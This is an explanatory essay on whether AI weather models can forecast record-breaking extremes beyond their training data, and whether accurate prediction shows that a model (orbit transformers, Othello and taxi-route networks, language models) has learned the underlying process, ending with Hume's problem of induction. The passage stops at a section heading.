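Climate change shifts the inputs of a weather model and makes record heat more common, but it does not change the laws of physics. Accurate forecasts of unprecedented weather are therefore possible in principle. The question is whether a model can learn to make them from a few decades of less extreme weather.

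### Interpolation and extrapolation

With one input, extrapolation is easy to define. If the training data cover temperatures from −10 to 35°C, a prediction for 20°C is interpolation and one for 40°C is extrapolation. With many inputs, one option is to count a prediction as extrapolation if its input lies outside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, point out that when there are many variables, nearly every new case is likely to fall outside the hull. They use a stricter definition of extrapolation, which requires at least one variable to be outside its training range. If the hottest days in the training data were calm and the windiest were cool, a hot, windy day could fall outside the hull even though each variable was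 within its range. That day would count as extrapolation only under the hull definition.

Extrapolation is difficult because different rules can fit the same data. The rules y = x and y = |x| agree on every positive number, so positive examples can't show which one a model has learned. At x = −3, however, the first gives −3 and the second gives 3. In a talk, Zhang and colleagues showed neural networks that fitted data between −2 and 2 almost perfectly but behaved arbitrarily outside that range.

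Predicting a weather record does not always require extrapolation in this sense. An AI weather model predicts a later state of the global atmosphere from the current one, and an ordinary current state may lead to a record. A temperature that breaks the record in London may also be common in Madrid, which the training data covers.

### Removing the strongest storms

Researchers can make sure a case is unfamiliar to a model by removing everything like it from the training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and then uses its own output to predict the next six. FourCastNet trains on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining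 observations with a physical model.

Strong tropical cyclones have low pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues therefore removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm. This took out a quarter of the data. They compared five training sets:

1. all the data from 1979 to 2015
2. no Category 3–5 storms anywhere
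3. a quarter of the data removed at random, but with every strong storm kept
4. no strong storms in the western Pacific
5. no strong storms in the North Atlantic

The researchers trained 25 networks, five on each training set, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They defined Category 5 as a pressure below 970 hPa.

One of these storms was Hurricane Lee, which intensified rapidly in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong storms reached Category 5, about a day late. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster would have seen a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that the forecast was wrong.

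The results were similar across all 20 storms. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the reduced training set, the networks predicted it would weaken towards the strengths they had trained on. Networks trained with data removed at random did about as well as those trained on all the data, so having less training data does not explain the failure.

Standard tests would have missed this failure. The networks trained without strong storms predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the other networks did. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

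The reduced training set still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These didn't help, probably because such storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. Pressure and wind are also related differently in the two kinds of storm. A case can therefore be unlike any in the training data even if the value of one of its variables is common there.

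Removing strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin hurt the forecasts much less. The networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on all the data. They had evidently learned something from strong storms in other basins that also applied in the western Pacific.

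*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models predicted the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. The researchers who studied those forecasts attribute the success to the models' training on similar events elsewhere in the world.

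Sun and colleagues tested one early model on one kind of weather. They expect other AI weather models to share this weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they did not test this. A removal test on a different kind of model went better. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from a model that generates rainfall over southeast Texas. They then gave the model the start of each withheld storm and a setting for extreme storms.

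For a typical withheld storm, 34.4 per cent of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. But this model produces scenarios for flood planning, not forecasts. It was also set to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one without such a setting.

### Records in heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested extrapolation without retraining any models. They collected values from 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 ERA5 record for the same place and calendar month. For 2020 alone, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. There were far fewer independent events, since one heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring points on the map.

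Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast. Across all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models also predicted too few records, and the more a record exceeded the old one, the further their forecasts fell short. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, which physical equations do not have.

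Two studies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). Both point out that the three AI models forecast an average. Training that minimises squared error rewards a network for predicting the mean of the possible outcomes. If there is an 80 per cent chance of 38°C and a 20 per cent chance of 42°C, the forecast that minimises expected squared error is 38.8°C. If the existing record is 40°C, that forecast shows no new record, despite the 20 per cent chance of one.

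### How selecting extremes penalises a good forecast

Their other objection is that Zhang and colleagues chose the cases by their outcomes. To see why this matters, suppose that each day's outcome is

y = s + n

where s is a signal that the forecaster can observe and n is noise that nobody can predict. Both are normally distributed and independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best forecast is s. If we group the days by forecast, the average outcome in each group equals the forecast, so the forecaster has no bias. But if we group the days by outcome, the average forecast is

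E[s | y] = y × Cov(s, y) / Var(y) = y × 1/(1 + 1) = y/2

On days when the outcome was 4, the ideal forecast averages 2, and on days when it was 6, the forecast averages 3. The shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, much like the errors Zhang and colleagues found, although this forecaster has no cap and no trouble with extrapolation. On extreme days, the noise was usually high as well as the signal, and nobody could have forecast the noise.

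A forecaster who doubles every forecast, from s to 2s, would seem to do better on days when the outcome was 4. On those days the doubled forecasts average 4 and have a mean squared error of 2, compared with 4.5 for the ideal forecasts. Over all days, however, the doubled forecasts have a mean squared error of 2 and the ideal ones 1. A test that covers only extreme outcomes therefore rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

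The same example shows that the dilemma cannot fully explain why HRES won. HRES simulates one possible future rather than forecasting an average. In the example, its forecast is s + m, where m is a new random draw with the same variance as n. On days when the outcome was 4, this forecast also averages 2, because m is independent of n. Its mean squared error on those days is 5.5, compared with 4.5 for the ideal forecaster. To win on extreme days, HRES must have had better information or exaggerated, or the reference data must have favoured it.

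Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, and also compared errors in the cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use had forecast a record, whether or not one followed. HRES still had smaller errors. An ideal average based on the same information would have had smaller errors than HRES in that comparison, so selection on outcomes can't explain the result.

A poor forecast of a record can still contain useful information about it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares models by using the same statistical method to turn each one's single forecasts into probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. As Van Velthoven and colleagues note, the method fits and tests the probabilities on the same data, so the gains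 might be smaller on future records.

### Scoring a range of forecasts

Newer AI models avoid the problem of averages by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same day. ECMWF has long done this with its physics model, which it runs 50 times from slightly different starting states. The share of forecasts above a threshold serves as the probability of exceeding it.

The usual score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and y is the actual temperature, then

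CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

where 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared term is the Brier penalty for the yes-or-no question "Will the temperature be at most z?", and the integral adds up the penalties over all temperatures. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only temperatures above a chosen threshold t, such as the old record:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

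Lower is better for both. The table applies the threshold-weighted score to the earlier example, where the record is 40°C and the temperature reaches 42°C on 20 per cent of days and 38°C on the rest.

| Forecast | Penalty at 42°C | Penalty at 38°C | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.8°C every day (the average) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 80% chance of 38°C, 20% chance of 42°C | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
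| 42°C every day | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

Someone who looked only at record days would prefer the forecast of 42°C every day, but the true probabilities score best over all days. The score remains proper because the tester fixes the threshold in advance and counts every day, including days when a forecast record did not happen.

### AI ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the length of the forecast, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was above all 50 physics forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave values near it a substantial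 probability.

These figures also cover only records that occurred, so an ensemble could improve them by predicting too many records. A statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble missed only 9 to 16 per cent of the records, but only 72 records occurred for every 100 it predicted. The number that occurred for every 100 predicted was 97 for WeatherNext 2 and 148 for the uncorrected physics ensemble.

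The Brier score takes false alarms into account. In forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than the physics ensemble, WeatherGen 21 per cent better and the corrected physics ensemble 14 per cent better. Selecting the record days therefore does not fully explain the AI ensembles' advantage on heat.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year, at a coarser resolution and with forecasts up to ten days ahead. They moved the threshold beyond the old record in steps measured in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics ensemble's at the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent better two standard deviations beyond it.

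This growing lead is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems. Only 28 heat values in the year were that far beyond the record, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble predicted about eight times as many such values as occurred, so the AI ensembles gained their lead mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 values that did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble's. For cold, however, all four AI ensembles also did better than the physics ensemble on the most extreme values that occurred.

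The gains for wind were smaller and less consistent. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles scored 16 to 19 per cent better than the physics ensemble at the old record, but the fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, scored 29 per cent worse. Ten days ahead, at two standard deviations beyond the record, two of the other three also scored slightly worse than the physics ensemble.

### Which data count as the truth?

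Nobody measures the temperature at every point on the globe, so these studies treat a reconstruction, such as ERA5 or the HRES analysis, as the truth. The HRES analysis is ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the moment an HRES forecast begins. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 at a coarser resolution and judged all the models against one reference at a time. The table gives the root mean squared errors of two-day forecasts for the records found in ERA5, in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind.

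| Model | Heat, judged by ERA5 | Heat, judged by HRES analysis | Wind, judged by ERA5 | Wind, judged by HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES ranks last of the four when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against its own analysis. Both columns use the same forecasts and the same selected records, so the change in ranking comes from the reference alone. For wind, HRES ranks first against both references, which supports Zhang and colleagues' finding.

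The October studies have the same problem. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen finished their training on the HRES analysis, which Wessel and colleagues also used as their main reference. With ERA5 as the reference instead, the two AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and at some times of day the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physics ensemble when ERA5 was the reference but not when the HRES analysis was.

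Wessel and colleagues therefore also used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. For forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10 per cent better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 7 per cent better. The AI ensembles missed 50 to 52 per cent of the station records entirely, while the physics ensemble missed 62 to 63 per cent. This comparison is the strongest evidence for the AI ensembles because none of the models had trained directly on the station data, but it shows a much smaller advantage than the comparison with the HRES analysis.

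Physics models would still be necessary even if AI scored better. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), the best AI models depend on physics models for training data and usually for the starting state of each forecast.

### What would a fair test look like?

The studies of record heat test something different from the removal of strong cyclones from training data. Wessel and colleagues showed that two AI ensembles forecast record heat in 2022 better than one physics ensemble did. A model could do so without extrapolating well, because the physics ensemble's spread was too narrow and many local records fall within the range of a global model's training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Both October studies also cover only one year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution.

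Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI ensembles with the physics ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the physics ensemble in about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and its ensembles were not well calibrated. Nobody had removed strong storms from FGN's training data, so it is still an open question whether an ensemble would have avoided FourCastNet's failure.

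Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics models still forecast record-breaking events better than learned models do. Their review left out preprints, and almost all the tests it covers on record-breaking events used models that forecast an average. For future tests, they recommend giving every model the same starting data, checking forecasts against a reference independent of all the models, such as weather stations, and reporting results separately for events inside and outside the range of the training data.

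That last separation requires care, because an event can be new to a place without being new to the model. The Dubai forecasts show that a tester has to search the whole training set for similar cases. The storms outside the tropics show that cases count as similar when the same kind of process produced them.

A more decisive experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers would remove the most extreme heat or the strongest storms from the training data of an AI ensemble, retrain it, and compare it with a copy trained without the same amount of ordinary data. They would fix the thresholds in advance, count false alarms as well as missed events, and check the forecasts against station readings or direct storm observations. Neither October study did this, although Wessel and colleagues suggest removal experiments as a next step. The obstacle is partly the computation required. Each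 of Sun and colleagues' 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors, and they chose FourCastNet because it took much less computation to train than newer models.

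## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the process behind the data?

AI weather models may have learned something like the laws of physics from their data, or they may have learned only patterns that predict the weather well without reflecting how it works. Seventeenth-century astronomy had a famous example of each.

### Kepler and Newton

Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His model predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but it did not explain the ellipses or help with other problems. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force,

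F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers tides and falling objects. For one planet orbiting the sun, the two approaches give practically the same forecasts, so accurate forecasts cannot show which of them a model has learned.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment around this contrast. They define a world model as a set of states and a map φ that assigns each input to a state. For a planet, the input is a list of past positions, and the state in Newtonian mechanics consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For a board game, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, and the rest of the game depends on the board, not on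 how the players reached it.

### The inductive bias probe

If a model has learned these states, it should generalise by state when it learns a new task from a few examples. The inductive bias probe tests this. When there are finitely many states, it works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Build a small dataset D of inputs, each with the label of its state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on D, which means training it a little further.
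4. Record the fine-tuned model's predictions, m_D, for other inputs.
5. Repeat with new labels and a fresh copy. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
6. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs, x and x′.

The probe does not measure accuracy, because the labels are random and a state missing from D has no correct label that the model could work out. It measures whether the model treats inputs in the same state alike (R-IB, for "respecting state") and inputs in different states differently (D-IB, for "distinguishing state"):

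R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = P( m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line. Input a is the move "right" and input b is "right, stay", so both end at position 2. Input c is "stay" and input d is "right, left", so both end at position 1. Each dataset gives the labels of a and d only. One learner uses the end position, so it gives b the label of a, and c the label of d. Another uses the number of moves, so it gives c the label of a, and b the label of d. The table shows their predictions for all four inputs under each of the four possible labellings of a and d.

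| Labels of positions 2 and 1 | Learner that goes by position | Learner that counts moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The first learner always gives a and b the same label, and c and d the same label, so its R-IB is 1. Its predictions for inputs in different states differ in two of the four datasets, so its D-IB is 0.5. With random labels, a perfect learner's expected D-IB is at most 0.5, and the published scores are on a scale where 1 is perfect. The learner that counts moves has an R-IB of 0.5 and a D-IB of 0.25, because it never predicts different labels for a and c or for b and d.

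Neither score is enough alone. A learner that gives every input the same label has an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, while one that labels each input by coin flip has the same D-IB as the perfect learner but an R-IB of 0.5.

### Ten million solar systems

To test for Newton's states, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded a sequence of planetary positions from each, for a total of 20 billion tokens. They trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (an R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

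Because masses and velocities vary continuously, the researchers used a version of the probe that compares the distances between the model's predictions with the distances between the predictions of an "oracle" that knows the true state. The fine-tuned transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

Some of this failure may have been unavoidable. A light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so no model could infer the mass from positions. But the result was also poor when Vafa and colleagues used pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave the model two of the correct outputs for each orbit.

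They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The predicted forces were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula, to summarise the predictions. Five random samples gave five different formulas, including these three:

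| Source | Formula |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that used the true states, so the search was able to find the law.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas are good evidence that its predictions did not follow Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it contained several other laws, because a formula search can easily return a different result for each random sample of predictions that follow no simple law.

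### Counters and boards

The researchers also applied the probe to a counter on a line of up to five positions, which they call a lattice, and to Othello, in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. After training on sequences of moves, all five types of network predicted a legal next move 100 per cent of the time on the lattice and at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello. The table gives the probe's scores for the transformer and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

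| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on the lattice clearly helped the LSTM. In Othello, it left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards.

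The networks seem to have grouped boards by their legal moves. In Othello, the trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This makes sense because separating boards that allow the same moves does little to improve next-move prediction, which is all the network was trained to do.

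However, the probe may understate what the networks learned from games. When the researchers fine-tuned them to judge which player had more tiles on the board, the transformer trained on games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one. Training on moves had evidently taught it something useful about boards that its R-IB and D-IB did not show.

### A transformer with a short memory

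Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' internal representations with an R² of only 0.86. A network without an accurate representation of space will have trouble calculating distances, and therefore forces.

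Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as plain numbers instead. At first, this made long forecasts unstable, because small errors accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to tolerate such errors.

They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

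next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

To predict an orbiting body's next position from only two earlier ones, a network has to account for the acceleration due to gravity, so it must compute something close to the force. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes found evidence of the force in the first network and of the ellipse in the second.

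| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The network that represented the ellipse more precisely also made more accurate forecasts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a curve fitted to many points less than a calculation based on two. In this experiment, choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts would have meant choosing a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one.

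These results explain the first experiment more than they refute it. The transformer learned to represent forces, but only after researchers changed its inputs and limited its memory to two positions. That limit builds in a large part of Newton's insight, namely that a planet's present position and velocity determine its future. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly points out that the designers of a model that recovers elliptical orbits from astronomical angles had restricted it to the kinds of curve that Kepler considered.

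The two studies also tested different things. Liu and colleagues used orbits around a single central mass, so their networks never had to work out how heavy a star was. They did not run the inductive bias probe, so their Newtonian network might still fail to use the force when it learns a new task from a few examples.

### Did the test erase the physics?

Another reply is that the original transformer had learned about forces and fine-tuning destroyed this knowledge. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning a copy of the network and training a linear probe on the unchanged original. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's. A linear probe applied directly to the positions reached only 0.45,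 so the network had done much of the computation needed to turn positions into forces.

Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This objection applies to the force predictions for our solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the odd formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on about 9,000 systems with stars of many masses.

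Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to predict a simulated supernova. A linear probe recovered almost nothing about the explosion's energy, with a correlation of about 0.2 at best, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 by teaching the network to estimate the energy during the test.

An inductive bias probe therefore measures the combined effect of what a model learned before fine-tuning and how fine-tuning changes the model. This is the relevant measure for a scientist who plans to fine-tune the model for a new task. A probe of the unchanged network is more informative about what the model had already encoded, but it cannot show whether the network uses that information.

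### A map of Manhattan

An earlier test needs no fine-tuning. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "north-west". They trained one model on shortest routes, one on slightly altered shortest routes and one on random walks. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns the models predicted were legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection at least 91 per cent of the time.

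Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model has learned a game. In a giant version of Connect 4, for example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested the models beyond the next turn. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. A true map scores 1 on this test. The model trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. A map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions. When unexpected detours replaced 1 per cent of turns, the share of the shortest-route model's routes that were valid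 fell from 99 per cent to about two-thirds.

The researchers concluded that none of the models had recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the activations, at least 90 per cent of the time, that the taxi was there.

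They also showed that the model uses this information. They edited the activations to "teleport" the taxi to a different intersection beside its destination, and in 93 per cent of 200 cases the model then chose the correct move from the new intersection. When they inserted a random intersection instead, the model chose that move only 8 per cent of the time.

The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, and most of the illegal turns happened because the signal for the current intersection was weak and another interfered with it. This happens mostly late in long rides that are still far from their destination, a situation that is very rare in the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent. The score for matching continuations rose only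 from 0.52 to 0.69, so much of that failure remained.

The other two models did have poor maps. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17 per cent in the other, although both predicted legal turns almost perfectly. Random walks visit the streets in many more combinations, and this variety seems to have mattered more than the size of the network.

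The re-analysis also found that intersections with the same legal moves tended to have similar patterns of activation in the random-walk model, even though the model could tell them apart. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves and still represent each state, which weakens one inference from Othello.

### States are only half of a process

A model may represent the current state well but mispredict what happens next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied this in AI systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart that balances a pole. Each system contains a network that predicts how its internal representation of the scene will change after each action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call the representation and predictor faithful if the representation preserves the true state and each prediction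 matches the representation the system computes from the next real observation.

None of the three systems tested was faithful. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards from images even when their internal predictions were already inaccurate a few steps ahead. When TD-MPC2 planned with its internal predictions alone, without the parts that had learned directly from rewards, its performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks because those parts had been compensating for the bad predictions.

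Probes can miss this kind of error. In a separate check, the researchers added noise to a simulator's model of how the state changes. Probes still recovered every state perfectly, but the predictions and rewards got worse.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found a similar mismatch in new transformers trained on orbits. Letting the network compare bodies' relative positions and motions reduced its mean squared forecast error from 0.20 to 0.06 (in units of the earth-sun distance squared). But its predicted orbits became worse at conserving angular momentum, which stays constant under Newton's laws.

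They also repeated a version of the force test. With relative coordinates and an extra training target based on how each body moves, the agreement between predicted and true force directions rose from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that changes in training can improve the result of an adaptation test, but they trained each model only once, and the result is still far from Newton's law.

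### From small transformers to frontier models

The orbit and taxi experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the underlying process. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, and the best is the shortest-route taxi models, whose behaviour and activations both suggest a poor map. But we can infer little from these transformers about what a leading language model has learned, because they were trained only on positions or turns. A language model is trained on text that states Newton's law in thousands of places, and it can write out its reasoning before it answers.

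Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. Most predictions were poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the problem before they could apply a law they had almost certainly encoded. The test covered only five solar systems and allowed no experiments.

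*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a better chance to find the process behind the data. It used 22 simulated worlds with invented laws of motion, so no model could recall the answer. A model places particles in a world, observes how they move, and revises its ideas over several rounds. It then submits a program that predicts new motions and a written explanation of the law. Another language model marks the explanation against a rubric written by people. To pass, the model being tested must predict well and identify the main features of the law.

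Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 per cent of the worlds with one attempt at each and 50 per cent with five. GPT-5.5 passed 22 and 36 per cent respectively. Slightly older models did far worse, with GPT-5.4 passing 5 per cent in five attempts, so the newest models may already do better than this.

Even here, prediction and explanation did not always improve together. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of the 11 models, but Claude Opus 4.7 passed more worlds. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving after the fourth round of experiments, but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Both models did worst in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions, mainly because they experimented too little. In one world the force changed over time, and a model missed this because it had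 measured the particles at too few moments.

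## What can patterns in data not reveal?

The transformer in the orbit experiments failed to learn Newton's law because of the network and its training, since another network extracted the force from similar data. If the data had fitted two different laws equally well, no learner could have identified the right one from the data alone. Several well-known arguments concern such limits, which apply to people as well as machines. These arguments are easy to overstate because each depends on what the learner may assume before seeing any data.

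### The next loaf of bread

Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), asked why the fact that bread has nourished us so far is a reason to expect that the next loaf will. Logic alone doesn't give us a reason, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Past experience doesn't give us one either, because using it to argue that the future will resemble the past assumes the conclusion.

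Tests on held-out data rely on the same assumption, because the test cases can't show that future cases will come from the same population.

Probability theory makes the assumption explicit without removing it. Suppose we draw a ball from an urn 100 times, putting it back each time, and 90 of the draws are white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives a family of rules for predicting the next draw, which in this case become

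P(next ball is white) = (90 + k) / (100 + 2k)

Here k is a positive number that measures how firmly we expected, before the first draw, that black and white would be equally common. With k = 1 the probability is 0.89, with k = 100 it is 0.63, and with k = 10,000 it is 0.50. Enough further draws would outweigh any fixed k, but the draws do not determine which k to start with.

Hume showed that a prediction needs an assumption that the data cannot prove. A doctor who learns from past patients needs such an assumption too, so this is no special reason to distrust machines. Hume still wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

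### Green or grue?

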